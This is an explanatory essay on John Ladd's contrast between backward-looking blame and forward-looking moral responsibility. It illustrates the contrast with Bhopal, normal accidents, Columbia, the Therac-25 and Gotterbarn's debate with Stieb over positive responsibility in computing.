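# John Ladd on blame and forward-looking responsibility

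## Why did John Ladd think the usual idea of responsibility was not enough?

John Ladd (1917–2011) was an American moral philosopher who argued that people confuse two different things when they use the word "responsibility". One is blame-responsibility, which is responsibility for a past harm and makes a person liable to blame, punishment or payment. The other is forward-looking responsibility, a moral concern for what will happen to other people, which calls for action to prevent harm. Ladd developed the distinction in writings on organizations, engineering, computers and an industrial disaster. In all of these settings, many people contribute to one outcome, and the usual tests for blame work badly.

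Ladd taught philosophy at Brown University for more than fifty years. The Providence Journal's *John Ladd Obituary* (2011) credits him with founding Brown's program in biomedical ethics, and according to Brown Alumni Magazine's *Obituaries* (2011), he sat on the American Philosophical Association's committee on computers. Four of his writings are relevant here. *Collective and Individual Moral Responsibility in Engineering* (1982) appeared in a magazine for engineers, and he published a paper on professional responsibility in organizations the same year. His chapter "Computers and Moral Responsibility" appeared in Gould's *The Information Web* (1989), a collection on the ethics of computer networks. In 1991 he published an essay on the gas leak at Bhopal, India, subtitled "An Essay on Moral Responsibility and Civic Virtue".

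### The conditions for blame

A lifeguard at a public pool is responsible for the swimmers at nine in the morning, although nothing has happened to any of them. If a child drowns at noon, people will ask whether the lifeguard was responsible for the death. Someone can have the first kind of responsibility without the second. A lifeguard who did everything possible was responsible for the child but is not at fault for the drowning. If the lifeguard instead slept through a quiet morning, he or she neglected the swimmers, even though there is no death to answer for.

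The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* calls these uses prospective and retrospective, and notes that philosophers have mostly studied the retrospective one, along with the question of what makes someone a moral agent at all. When the word entered the European languages in the late eighteenth century, it was used in debates about government that answers to the people. Philosophers tied it closely to free will and desert only in the twentieth century, so the usual idea of responsibility, which Ladd found inadequate, is not the oldest one.

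The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart divided the word more finely, into four senses. Many discussions of computing and responsibility rely on them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes. At the pool they come out like this:

- Role-responsibility means having the duties of a social position: the lifeguard must watch the water.
- Causal responsibility means having brought something about: a broken drain cover can be responsible for a drowning, and nobody resents the drain cover.
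- Liability-responsibility means being the one who must pay or take the punishment: a court may find against the pool's owner.
- Capacity-responsibility means being able to understand what the rules require, to reason about it and to control one's conduct: a sober adult has this ability and a toddler does not.

Blame-responsibility is closest to liability and, like liability, normally requires fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most accounts share. The person must have contributed causally to the outcome with some control over it, must have known or been in a position to know that the action could lead to harm, and must have been free to act otherwise. People commonly excuse themselves by denying one of these conditions, saying that it wasn't their doing, that they couldn't have known, or that they had no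 choice.

These conditions are easy enough to apply when there is one lifeguard and one swimmer. Now suppose that the pool's manager had dropped the second lifeguard on weekdays, the town council had cut the pool's budget, a contractor had installed a faulty alarm, and the lifeguard on duty had turned away to help someone else. If any one of them had acted differently, the child might have lived. Each contributed to the death, but none controlled the outcome. Each also knew too little to foresee it. The council knew about the budget but not the staffing, and the manager knew about the staffing but not the faulty alarm.

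Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding who is responsible for an outcome that many people contributed to. The later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which investigators traced to design errors, human errors, company culture and poor training. The earlier entry reports the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's point that the person at fault, such as a designer, is often not the person whose act directly produced the harm, such as a user. No one person then meets all the conditions, even though someone meets each one.

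Several people at the pool could have acted better. But each can truthfully point to somebody else, and the tests for blame give them good reason to do so.

### Bhopal

Union Carbide, an American chemical company, owned 50.9 percent of the Indian subsidiary that ran a pesticide plant in Bhopal's Old Town. Indian investors, including the national government, held the rest. The plant stored methyl isocyanate, a poison that reacts violently with water, in large tanks. Eckerman and Børsen reconstruct the night of December 2, 1984, in *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities for Preventing Chemical Disasters*. A supervisor new to the unit told untrained workers to run water through the pipes with a hose, but forgot to tell them to insert the disc that keeps water from going the wrong way. Toward midnight, workers noticed gas in the air. Leaks were common, so the staff decided no action was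 necessary. Then the pressure in a tank began to rise. The main public alarm sounded at about two in the morning, after injured people had begun arriving at the hospital.

About 43 tons of the chemical spread over the city and reached more than 500,000 people. Eckerman and Børsen estimate that between 3,000 and 10,000 people died in the first weeks. The official figure in 1991 was 3,928. How the water got into the tank is still disputed. Union Carbide maintains that a disgruntled worker put it there directly, while activists hold that it came from the hose through an extra connecting pipe.

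However that dispute is settled, many people played a part in the disaster. Union Carbide chose to store the chemical long-term in two big tanks, whereas its plant in West Virginia used small barrels or small batches. A manager with orders to save money cut back on safety. The state government had set aside a zone for dangerous industries but let the company build this unit near the railway station. On the night itself, the cooling system and the gas scrubber were out of use, and the tank's temperature alarm did not work.

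Knowledge of the danger was scattered, as were the causes. A 1976 company manual described the runaway reaction with water. A May 1982 company audit listed 61 hazards, 30 of them major, but concluded that nothing required immediate correction. The workers with the hose had no training. The plant's trade union had distributed 6,000 posters about the danger, and officials responded by firing union leaders.

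Ladd's essay describes a flood of "blame rhetoric" after the leak. Americans and Indians blamed each other, as did the company and the government. According to UCLA, the American attorney Melvin Belli filed a $15 billion suit in an American court on December 7, within a week of the leak. In March 1985 the Indian government took over the right to represent all the victims, and it later refused an offer of $350 million and demanded $3.3 billion. These disputes mattered because a survey that December had found three quarters of the affected workforce unable to work, and their families needed money, but each accusation also served to clear the accuser.

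Ladd saw Bhopal as a typical case of a new kind of catastrophe, the "normal accident", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal* that two properties of a system make such accidents unavoidable in the long run. The first is complexity, which means that the parts interact in ways no designer or operator can fully anticipate, so two or three small failures can combine and defeat the safeguards. The second is tight coupling, which means that there is so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can work out what is going on. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can fill in for a dean who falls ill. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

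Perrow developed the theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where four failures occurred together. Operators could have handled any of them alone, and three had happened before. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Perrow writes that in the purest accidents of this type, "no one did anything seriously wrong". Such accidents are about as hard a case for blame-responsibility as one could construct, because people cause grave harm but nobody meets the conditions for blame.

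Ladd begins by comparing normal accidents with calamities that people initiate and with natural disasters, which shows why the usual idea of responsibility has trouble with such accidents. Someone who sets fire to a crowded building is clearly to blame. No one is to blame when an earthquake destroys a town, and people turn to rescue and rebuilding. An accident at a chemical plant falls between the two. People built the plant, ran it and profited from it, so it would be evasive to treat a gas leak as a natural disaster. But no one set out to poison a city, so the search for a culprit tends to end with whoever was closest to the tank.

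Bhopal is a problematic example, however, because Perrow does not count it as a normal accident. He writes that designers, managers and workers all made large mistakes there and that the disaster was clearly avoidable. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), a review of Perrow's book, instead lists Bhopal among the disasters that bore the theory out. Perrow's view seems better, because the plant had its scrubber out of use and 30 major hazards on file, and so could fail without a mysterious interaction of small faults.

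This weakens Ladd's position somewhat, because if people made large mistakes, then blame has proper targets. Eckerman and Børsen blame Union Carbide, through its subsidiary, and the governments of India and of the state. But the case for forward-looking responsibility still stands, and may even be stronger. People who care about others can do a great deal to prevent an avoidable accident, but little to prevent an inevitable one, short of not building the plant. The mistakes also do not necessarily mean that bad individuals were the problem. Pariso (2015), in *Bhopal and Engineering Ethics*, finds that the engineers involved mostly acted ethically, and that their actions failed to prevent the disaster for structural reasons.

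Perrow also makes two observations that count against relying on blame alone. First, investigators usually blame the operators before anything else. If the operators were at fault, the plant can replace them and keep its design. Second, after Bhopal the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. They did not become catastrophes because other conditions, such as the wrong wind or a crowded neighborhood without warning, were absent. Without thousands of deaths there was far less to blame anyone for, but someone concerned with preventing the next leak would have taken all 17 very seriously.

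### Civic virtue

Ladd called the concern he had in mind "civic virtue". Murata (2006), in *From Challenger to Columbia*, reports that Ladd's Bhopal essay contrasts the broad moral notion of responsibility with a narrow one that covers only a person's assigned job and is naturally expressed as "It's my job, not his" or the reverse. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Proactive Responsibility* (2019) includes a story, without a source, about a Bhopal worker who saw an open valve and left it open because closing it was the next shift's task. The story may not be true, but if it is, the worker kept to the job description and might well escape blame, even though the valve stayed open.

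Calling the concern for safety a virtue makes it a trait of character, a standing readiness to notice danger to others and act on it, which no list of duties could fully spell out. Calling it civic extends it to everybody. In a passage that Murata quotes, Ladd complains that society has left this concern to "heroes, troublemakers and nuts". People treat whistleblowing as a matter of private choice and private risk, but Ladd thought all citizens had a duty to call attention to hazards, and that this was "not just something optional".

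Murata applies the idea to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, after a piece of foam had damaged its wing at launch. During the flight, NASA engineers tried and failed three times to get pictures of the wing. One of them wrote an e-mail warning of grave danger and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it. He told investigators that he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

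This engineer was concerned, but acting on his concern meant going against what his workplace expected, and a lecture on virtue would not have changed that. Murata therefore makes a needed addition to Ladd by treating civic virtue as something an organization, as well as a person, can have or lack. Murata also extends the responsibility to Congress and the White House, whose political and economic decisions constrained NASA.

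Ladd had made the general argument two years before the Bhopal essay. In the abstract of the 1989 chapter, available on PhilArchive, he argues that advanced technology, and computing above all, raises new kinds of ethical problem that call for "considerable restructuring of our traditional ethical categories". He denied that a philosopher's job in such cases is to apply a ready-made category to the new situation, as many people suppose. At Bhopal the ready-made category was fault, and applying it more skilfully would have produced a more accurate list of defendants. The kind of category Ladd wanted would have made the plant's managers, the company's directors in America and the officials who approved the site all responsible for the people living near the railway station, even when nothing had leaked.

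## How do Ladd's two kinds of responsibility differ?

In his 1982 paper on professional responsibility in organizations, Ladd defined moral responsibility as, roughly, "the concern of people for people". The definition does not involve fault or punishment. Ladd reserved the word "moral" for forward-looking responsibility and treated accountability as something that exists only inside organizations. Michael Davis quotes the definition in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces* (2010). He finds Ladd's view of accountability too narrow, since a stranger can also call someone to account for a misdeed.

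In the 1989 chapter, Ladd described forward-looking responsibility as non-exclusive, writing that "one person's being responsible does not entail that other persons are not also responsible" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He added that responsibility is more commonly "indirect and remote" than direct.

"Negative responsibility" can mean two different things. Writers on computing who follow Ladd use it for blame-responsibility and call forward-looking responsibility "positive". In a 1973 critique of utilitarianism, the British philosopher Bernard Williams used it for the doctrine that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. In his example, an army captain invites a traveller, Jim, to shoot one captive so that nineteen others can go free. If Jim refuses, the captain's men will kill all twenty, and on this doctrine Jim would be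 responsible for the deaths. Williams rejected the doctrine. It is closer to forward-looking responsibility than to blame, but Ladd does not need to accept it, because people can have a responsibility to prevent harm without being as responsible for it as those who inflict it.

"Forward-looking" also describes some philosophers' attempts to justify blame and punishment only by their good effects on future conduct. *Moral Responsibility Must Look Back* (2024) argues against these attempts that holding people responsible must involve the belief that they deserve something for what they did. This argument does not apply to Ladd, because he was describing a different kind of responsibility rather than offering a new justification for blame.

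### The contrast

Side by side, the two kinds look like this:

| | Blame-responsibility | Forward-looking responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in time | Concerns a harm that has happened | Concerns what may happen to others |
| Ground | Fault | Power, which includes knowledge |
| Does one bearer release the others? | People often act as if it did | No |
| Effect of a good excuse | Removes the blame | Leaves work to do |
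| What failure shows | That someone acted wrongly | That someone may care too little about others |

Both kinds of responsibility can require future action. Liability arises from a past event, but as Davis points out, it consists of things still to do, such as paying compensation or apologizing. The two kinds differ in why the person must act. A pool owner owes a family money because their child drowned, whereas a lifeguard must watch the water whether or not anyone has ever drowned there.

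The two kinds of responsibility also differ in what they require. *Collective forward-looking responsibility of patient advocacy organizations* explains that forward-looking responsibility obliges people to behave in a way that promotes a certain state of affairs, not to perform a particular act. A lifeguard, for example, has to keep swimmers safe throughout the shift by whatever means are needed, whereas a debtor's obligation ends once the debt is paid.

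An excuse that removes blame may also leave forward-looking responsibility in place. "I couldn't have known" is a good answer to blame. Davis argues that it excuses engineers from nothing else, and that they must still try to find out what they need to know and, after an accident, explain their part and work out how to prevent another. Van de Poel and Sand observe that people may be unable to discover a new technology's risks before the harm occurs, and that philosophers commonly assume nobody is responsible for what they cannot control. But the control that matters may depend on the kind of responsibility. Someone who cannot foresee a particular accident may still be able to start small, watch for trouble and stop.

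Davis gives a more everyday example, in which a sober driver keeping to the speed limit hits a cat that has run out from between parked cars. The driver had no choice and no warning, and is not at fault, but Davis thinks he should stop and see whether he can help the cat. A colleague who grew up in the countryside told Davis that people there are much less likely to feel this way. But if the driver had hit a child, few would doubt that he must stop. A pedestrian who saw the accident should help the child too, even though the pedestrian did nothing to cause it.

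A careful person can deserve blame for one bad mistake, while a careless person can go years without harming anyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when people praise someone as responsible, or criticize someone as irresponsible, they are referring to a virtue or the lack of it. The worker in the story about the Bhopal valve may have lacked that virtue without being to blame. A single lapse is weak evidence of character, since a lifeguard who cares a great deal about the swimmers may still fall asleep.

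### Power as the ground of responsibility

Ladd wrote in 1982 that responsibilities are "not incurred or acquired like obligations". People incur an obligation by doing something, such as making a promise. On Ladd's account, they are responsible because of their position, especially a position of power, by which he meant mainly "superior knowledge and ability to affect outcomes". If a child is drowning and only one person on the beach is a strong swimmer, that person has a responsibility that the others lack, despite not having chosen to be the only one.

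Williams's doctrine raises the worry that responsibility for whatever one fails to prevent would have no limit. Tying responsibility to power helps with this worry, because an engineer who can halt a launch then has more responsibility than a clerk who has heard a rumor.

Robaey, Spruit and van de Poel (2017), in *The Food Warden*, offer a little evidence that people do reason this way. They brought together eleven people from industry, government and science to discuss an imaginary packet of engineered bacteria that would sit inside meat packaging and detect spoilage. Participants considered who should deal with each safety problem and whom they would blame if something went wrong. What each party was able to do played an important role in defining its responsibilities. The group was small, nobody from the invited consumer organizations came, and the researchers do not generalize from the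 results.

Robaey and colleagues also discuss benefit as a rival ground for responsibility. Owners profit from a technology, so perhaps they should bear a special responsibility to learn about its risks. Power and benefit often go together, but a small shareholder may profit from a product while knowing nothing about it, and an outside researcher may discover a dangerous flaw and gain nothing. Under Ladd's account, the researcher has a responsibility, which seems right, but the shareholder has rather little, which is more debatable.

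Davis rejects the idea that responsibility is grounded in power. He holds that people become responsible largely by voluntarily taking responsibility, and he illustrates this with a joke. During the Reign of Terror, a priest, a lawyer and an engineer are sentenced to the guillotine. The blade stops just short of the priest's neck, and the executioner lets him go. The same happens to the lawyer. The engineer lies down facing the blade, looks up and shouts, "Stop! I think I see the problem!"

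The engineer did not build, install or maintain the guillotine, and repairing it was not his job. He did have superior knowledge, but according to Davis, he became responsible for fixing the machine only by speaking. Davis thinks the same is true of engineers as a profession. They have chosen to take on tasks that other people avoid, and in return they have gained the public's trust and fairly well-paid work.

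However, the guillotine is a poor test of Ladd's view. Once repaired, it would kill the engineer and then other people, so concern for people gives him good reason to keep quiet. Suppose instead that an engineer on vacation sees a cracked bolt on a fairground ride as children are climbing aboard. She does not work there and has promised nothing, but she could warn someone in a minute. If she says nothing, she has failed those children, and the fact that she never volunteered would not excuse her.

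Davis supplies the best reply to his own objection. In the same article, he describes a woman who could have saved a drowning child with little risk or trouble but knowingly did not. He says that we hold her morally responsible for the death, and he uses the case to show that a person can be responsible for something without causing it. But the woman had not undertaken anything either. She had knowledge and ability, which is what Ladd meant by power.

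Davis could reasonably answer that rescues are special, because the danger is urgent and helping takes little effort. The engineer on vacation must warn the operator about the bolt, but she need not come back every weekend to inspect the other rides. The fairground's own inspector must, because he took the job. So power can create a responsibility without any voluntary act, and voluntary acts can extend it much further. Ladd can accept this, since he called a difference of power only "one of the principal factors" that make one person responsible and not another.

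### Legalism

Ladd's resistance to treating responsibilities as obligations was part of his wider opposition to "legalism", which he attacked in a 1978 essay on medical ethics. Legalism is the attitude that moral conduct is a matter of following rules and that moral relationships consist of the duties and rights those rules determine. Ladd thought rights in particular fit medicine badly. A person who claims a right makes a demand, which they may usually back with force, and sets one party against another. Only competent adults can have rights in Ladd's sense, because having a right requires being able to choose not to exercise it.

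Much of what happens between a doctor and a patient does not involve claiming rights. A patient who asks for advice is not making a demand, and an unconscious patient cannot choose to exercise or waive a right. Ladd warned that insisting on a right may destroy a relationship, because it implies that trust has gone. He wanted to replace the ethics of rights with an ethics of responsibility, in which people use discretion to find a response that fits the situation. A rule has to describe in advance the situations it covers, whereas someone who is concerned for a patient, or for the people living near a plant, can respond to a danger that the rule's writers never imagined.

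This is persuasive about medicine but unfair to the law. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* reports the legal scholar Peter Cane's view that responsibility for preventing future harm is as important in law as responsibility for past harm. Davis also sees no reason why the law could not include a concern for people by requiring certain tasks. Courts in negligence cases already ask whether someone took reasonable care, which no list of rules fully defines. So the difference between blame-responsibility and forward-looking responsibility is not the difference between law and morality. Ladd has a stronger case for the smaller claim that a law requiring an inspector to visit a plant every month cannot easily make the inspector care about what is there.

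### Can a responsibility belong to everyone?

Non-exclusiveness may not distinguish forward-looking responsibility from blame as sharply as Ladd suggests. Davis observes that liability is "not like weight", which becomes lighter for each person as more people carry it. Splitting a bill does reduce what each person pays, but several people can each be fully to blame. If two hunters shoot the same bystander at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, it would be odd to excuse both because neither shot was necessary. In practice, though, people looking for a culprit tend to stop once they find one, while people trying to prevent the next accident have no reason to stop there.

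Ten people can each have the same responsibility, so the familiar objection that what is everyone's responsibility is no one's fails as a point of logic. *Research funders' roles and perceived responsibilities*, a study of Swedish research funders, raises the objection about getting research results into clinical practice, where it might turn out that nobody is responsible if a whole team is. As a prediction about how people behave, the objection may well be correct, and a small calculation shows when.

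Suppose three engineers can review the design of an elevator brake that contains a fault, and each has a one in two chance of spotting it. If only one checks the design, the fault gets through half the time. If all three check independently, it gets through one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½), because all three have to miss it.

Now suppose that each engineer relies on the other two and reads less carefully. If each one's chance of spotting the fault is *p*, all three miss it with probability (1 − *p*)³. At 30 percent each, the fault gets through about 34 percent of the time, which is still better than with one attentive engineer. At 20 percent, it gets through about 51 percent of the time, which is slightly worse. The break-even point is just under 21 percent, so sharing the responsibility does harm only if it reduces each engineer's attentiveness by well over half. That is a large reduction,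 but not an absurd one for a busy person who assumes that two colleagues are also looking.

The calculation assumes that the engineers' mistakes are independent. If all three use the same checklist and the fault is not on it, the second and third reviews add nothing.

The remedy is to name an owner without releasing the others from responsibility. Suppose one engineer owns the review and keeps her 50 percent chance of catching the fault, while the other two rely on her and have only a 20 percent chance each. The fault then gets through 32 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8), compared with 50 percent if the owner checks alone. Even if the owner relaxes a little and her chance drops to 40 percent, the fault gets through only about 38 percent of the time. The objection is therefore a good reason to make sure a particular person is checking, but it doesn't justify telling everybody else that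 the brake is not their concern.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ladd warned in 1989 that talk of collective responsibility can hold back improvement if nobody investigates what went wrong. He also wanted people to assume that someone is responsible "no matter how difficult it may be to determine". But he focused more on showing that many people can be responsible than on explaining how they should divide the work.

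The philosopher Henry Richardson discusses the division in *Institutionally Divided Moral Responsibility* (1999). He describes forward-looking responsibility as looking out for some range of concerns over some stretch of the future. Parents, for example, have a responsibility to feed, rear and educate their children. Richardson says that people "accrue or take on" this kind of responsibility, which allows for both Ladd's view and Davis's. Against much recent virtue ethics, he stresses that there are important moral rules. He also holds that people may need to revise those rules or make them more specific, which raises the question of who should do so.

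He answers that institutions, including customs as well as laws, divide this responsibility and can change the division. When parents' control over a child's religious upbringing conflicts with the public's interest in raising just citizens, the US Constitution gives the Supreme Court a pivotal role in deciding who has authority. Parents and other citizens still have some influence through the opinions they form.

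Unlike Ladd, Richardson provides a way for one person to have more of a responsibility than others who could also act. In the elevator firm, a procedure would name the engineer responsible for the review, and the firm could change the procedure if it worked badly. But any division of responsibility creates boundaries where tasks can be missed, and the valve at Bhopal was at the boundary between two shifts. In *Responsibility as a Virtue*, Garrath Williams (2008) argues that institutions specify many of people's responsibilities but also need responsible people to sustain them and address their failings. If that is right, an organization needs both Richardson's division of responsibility and Ladd's concern, because no procedure covers cases where the procedure itself has failed.

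### Blame for neglect

Richardson mentions that he had agreed to watch his nieces while they swam, and that neglecting this responsibility "would have been a moral fault". The remark raises a problem for anyone who wants to separate Ladd's two kinds of responsibility. If people can be at fault for neglecting a forward-looking responsibility, then they can be to blame for neglecting it, so blame seems to apply wherever forward-looking responsibility does.

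Robaey and colleagues add capacity and wrongdoing to the usual conditions for blame, and neglect is one way of doing wrong. Ibo van de Poel, one of the three, gives a more detailed account. He thinks a person can become accountable for a harm by breaching a duty and thereby causing it, or by failing to discharge a responsibility to prevent it. For neglect, he requires much less of a causal link. It is enough that the person had a responsibility to prevent the harm and did not do what it required, and that the harm occurred. She may still escape blame if she has a reasonable excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion.

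Suppose the person in charge of reviewing the elevator brake skips the review, and the brake later fails. She had only an even chance of spotting the fault, so she might have missed it anyway, and nobody can prove that her neglect caused the accident. On van de Poel's account, she must still answer for the accident because preventing it was her responsibility and she did nothing. Handing the review to a junior colleague would not have freed her from that responsibility, because she would then have had to supervise the colleague.

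The two kinds of responsibility are distinct but not independent, because someone who neglects a forward-looking responsibility without an excuse becomes a proper target of blame. Assigning clear responsibilities beforehand also reduces the problem of many hands, since it makes it easier to find out afterward who neglected theirs.

*Varieties of responsibility* holds, however, that blaming innovators for the failures of their products makes them less willing to learn about defects and to take forward-looking responsibility. That probably depends on what people get blamed for. Engineers who expect blame for overlooking a defect have a reason to look for defects, but if they expect blame for any defect that comes to light, they have a reason not to look, or not to report what they find. If blame is to support forward-looking responsibility, we should blame people for neglect and concealment,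 and not blame those who find and report defects.

In *Reparations for Caribbean Slavery*, McKeown defends using both kinds of responsibility at once in a very different setting. The political philosopher Iris Young distinguished a "liability model", which holds particular agents liable for particular past wrongs, from a "social connection model", in which everyone connected to an injustice shares a forward-looking responsibility for change. In assessing the Caribbean states' claim for reparations, McKeown uses the liability model to identify who should pay and the social connection model to extend responsibility for change to people who owe nothing as wrongdoers.

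## What does the distinction mean for people who build computer systems?

A programmer can harm thousands of people they never meet, and then blame the computer. Ladd discussed both problems in his 1989 chapter. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that computers had brought new institutions and modes of conduct, new vices and virtues, and "new ways of helping and new ways of abusing other people". Donald Gotterbarn (2001), a computer scientist at East Tennessee State University who built on the chapter, gives an example from the summer of 1991. Someone changed three lines in a telephone signaling program of several million lines. Nobody tested the change because it looked insignificant, and it caused a major outage in the United States.

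Ladd also explained why people lose sight of their responsibility when they use computers. According to the older of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's two entries on the subject, he thought that people stop noticing a computer system and so fail to consider how it affects what they do. They treat the technology as ethically neutral and forget that somebody chose to use it. They also feel that they have handed their decisions over to the computer, because it does work that a person used to answer for. For example, an applicant could once ask a bank clerk why he had turned down a loan, but if a program turns it down, the clerk can say that the computer decided.

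Ladd would not have accepted this excuse. He called it "anthropomorphic nonsense" to ascribe moral responsibility to systems, both social and technological. The bank's managers chose the loan program and can stop using it, so they are responsible. Ladd's claim is harder to accept for social systems. If a bank is a social system, then calling it responsible is also nonsense, yet a bank can pay compensation and change its procedures, which a loan program cannot. The remark works better as a warning that an employee who blames the company may be evading responsibility in the same way as one who blames the machine.

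Ladd did not oppose automation. He thought computers were better than people at working quickly and accurately for long unbroken periods, while people were better at handling surprises that call for judgment. But he held that people must remain able to take back control wherever a computer error could be disastrous, even if the task doesn't require judgment.

Gotterbarn credits Ladd with the term "task responsibility", meaning responsibility limited to one narrowly defined job. The worker in the Bhopal story saw his job this way when he left the valve for the next shift. In software, the job is often defined by a written specification, and a programmer who has met it may feel that nothing more is required.

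Gotterbarn illustrates this with an invented case. Fred, a consultant, wins a contract to build a cheaper accounting system for a government. He discusses it with Jim, a manager who knows where the old system wastes money but not how the clerks work from day to day. Joanne, one of Fred's engineers, designs the input screens. The system passes its acceptance test, but the clerks find that they have to go back and forth between several screens to enter a single paper form. They complain so much that the government returns to the old, expensive system. Joanne can say that it was not her job to get copies of the forms.

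### Two ways of avoiding responsibility

Gotterbarn says practitioners avoid responsibility in two ways, one of which is to treat computing as ethically neutral. They approach a program like a crossword puzzle, as something to solve exactly as given. He partly attributes this to their training. Students learn by writing programs that find, say, the least common multiple of a set of numbers, and nobody gets hurt if the answer is wrong.

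He then describes a programmer who wrote software for raising and lowering a large X-ray device on a support pole. The program moved the device accurately to every position, from the top of the pole down to the tabletop. After installation, a technician told a patient to get off the table and then set the device to tabletop height. The patient had not heard and was crushed to death between the device and the table. Gotterbarn suggests that if the programmer had thought about how people would use the device, he might have required an extra confirmation before it moved to the tabletop.

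In another of Gotterbarn's cases, a defense contractor built a shoulder-held missile launcher. The specification required it to destroy a certain type of helicopter at 1,000 yards with 97 percent efficiency, and it did better than that. But a software error sometimes made the launcher overheat and fatally burn the person holding it. The government refused to make the final payment, and the company sued, arguing that it had complied fully with the specification and was not responsible for the deaths. Gotterbarn calls both cases real but gives no source for either, so they are better as illustrations than as evidence of how often such things happen.

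The other way to avoid responsibility is to spread the blame among so many people that no one's share seems to matter. In the accounting case, Joanne should have shown draft screens to the clerks, Jim should have involved them, and Fred should have understood the task better. Each can blame the other two. Gotterbarn finds this paradoxical, because people start by listing everyone who failed and end by concluding that no one is responsible. He traces the habit to a "malpractice model" of responsibility, in which the aim is to find the right party to sue.

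Gotterbarn lists the normal accident as one of the excuses, because developers can use the idea to suggest that complex systems just fail. Ladd used the same idea to argue for a broader notion of responsibility. Their views are still close, since neither thinks that complexity excuses anyone from responsibility.

### What Gotterbarn added to Ladd

Gotterbarn's remedy is forward-looking responsibility, which he calls "positive responsibility". He keeps Ladd's view that it is non-exclusive and often indirect, and adds that people can have it to varying degrees. For instance, Fred has more of it than his colleagues because he knew how limited Jim's knowledge was. This fits Ladd's view that superior knowledge is a ground of responsibility.

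Some of Gotterbarn's other additions depart from Ladd. He says positive responsibility also concerns what people ought to have done in the past, so it covers some of what Ladd left to accountability. He also thinks almost any ethical theory can support it, whether the theory is based on rules or consequences.

Gotterbarn's largest addition is a special duty for professionals, a "higher degree of care". A plumber must make sure that the pipes do not injure anyone, but need not advise the customer about how a new system might affect the customer's business or the environment. Gotterbarn holds that computing professionals must also try to maximize the good their work does for everyone it affects. Fred therefore has obligations to the taxpayers, and must try to persuade the government to bring back the new accounting system. His company would presumably profit if it did, which makes it awkward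 for him to speak for the taxpayers. On Ladd's view, a programmer has more responsibility than a plumber only if the programmer knows more or can affect more people.

Gotterbarn ends by claiming that the disasters he lists at the start, including the telephone outage, would not have occurred if practitioners had adopted this sense of responsibility. That claim is too strong, because a programmer who cares about telephone users has a good reason to test three changed lines but could test them and still miss the fault. Ladd's position does not require Gotterbarn's claim.

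### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer patients with radiation. Over two years in the 1980s it gave six patients massive overdoses, contributing to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analyzed the case, concluded that it was hard to place the blame on a single person.

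The operators were closest to the harm. One testified that the machine gave many cryptic error messages, most of which did not involve patient safety. She had become used to ignoring them, so she failed to notice that the machine was about to overdose a patient. She could say with some justice that she had no way of knowing. A programmer who made an error never touched the controls, and could hardly have foreseen that the testing, the interface and the follow-up would also be bad. Whoever exaggerated the machine's reliability did something wrong but did not write the faulty code. Any one person's failing might have been harmless without the others, so everyone had at least a partial excuse.

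But there were six overdoses, and after each of the first five there was another patient to protect. People could have protected that patient without settling whose fault the last overdose was. The manufacturer could have told hospitals to stop using the machine until it understood what had happened. A hospital could have stopped using it on its own and warned others. The programmers could have looked for errors, and the interface designers could have made dangerous messages look different from trivial ones. The operators had the least power, but even they could have complained that nobody could tell what the messages meant.

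Blame also becomes easier to assign as the overdoses accumulate. "We couldn't have foreseen it" may be a decent excuse for the first overdose, but it is a poor one for the sixth, at least from anyone who had received a report of an earlier overdose and not followed it up. That person neglected a responsibility to prevent the next one and, on van de Poel's account, must answer for it.

Gotterbarn criticizes Leveson for calling the deaths "accidents" and for concluding, as he reads her, that nobody can assign responsibility for them. The criticism seems a little unfair, because it may be hard to blame any single person when many people are responsible. He is right that the developers were responsible even if no single person was to blame, but the hospitals could also have switched the machine off.

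### The dispute with Stieb

In *A critique of positive responsibility in computing* (2008), James Stieb defended programmers against ideals he considered vague and impossible. He attacked the view that computer professionals are responsible for an unspecified list of "undesirable events", and that most if not all computer disasters would be avoidable if people truly understood responsibility. He objected that such ideals would require programmers to satisfy society's needs, although people disagree about what those are and nobody has the authority to impose an answer. He thought they turned ethics into a kind of altruism. He also argued that positive responsibility is hard to apply, does little to change how people work, and involves confusing efficient engineering with morally good engineering.

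In *Overcoming Barriers to Including Ethics and Social Responsibility in Computing Courses*, Greer and Wolf report that Stieb called benefit to humanity an "unnecessary and unfortunate 'add on'" in professional codes. He wanted professionals to be free to concentrate on the quality of the product and the immediate safety of the user.

Three replies appeared in the same journal. In *Once More Unto the Breach*, Gotterbarn (2008) denied holding the view that Stieb attacked. He was partly right, since his 2001 claim was about four disasters rather than most disasters, but he had made it without hedging. In *Critiquing a critique*, Miller (2008) thought that Stieb still raised important questions about how the profession should regard bugs and the public good. Miller urged engineers not to abandon the public good, though Greer and Wolf note that he did not spell out what it involves.

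Huff (2008), in *It is Not All Straw, But it Can Catch Fire*, used the idea of a "moral ecology", roughly the set of values that prevails in an organization. He thought Stieb's misreading reflected the ecology of organizations devoted narrowly to financial success, and that the ecologies of organizations devoted to customers or to quality could be shown to matter more. Stieb answered in 2009 that the inflated reading of Gotterbarn and Ladd persisted even though Gotterbarn had rejected it. This shifted his target from what Gotterbarn believed to how other people read him. Stieb added that the reading did not belong to any one moral ecology, and that nobody could show one ecology to be more important than the rest.

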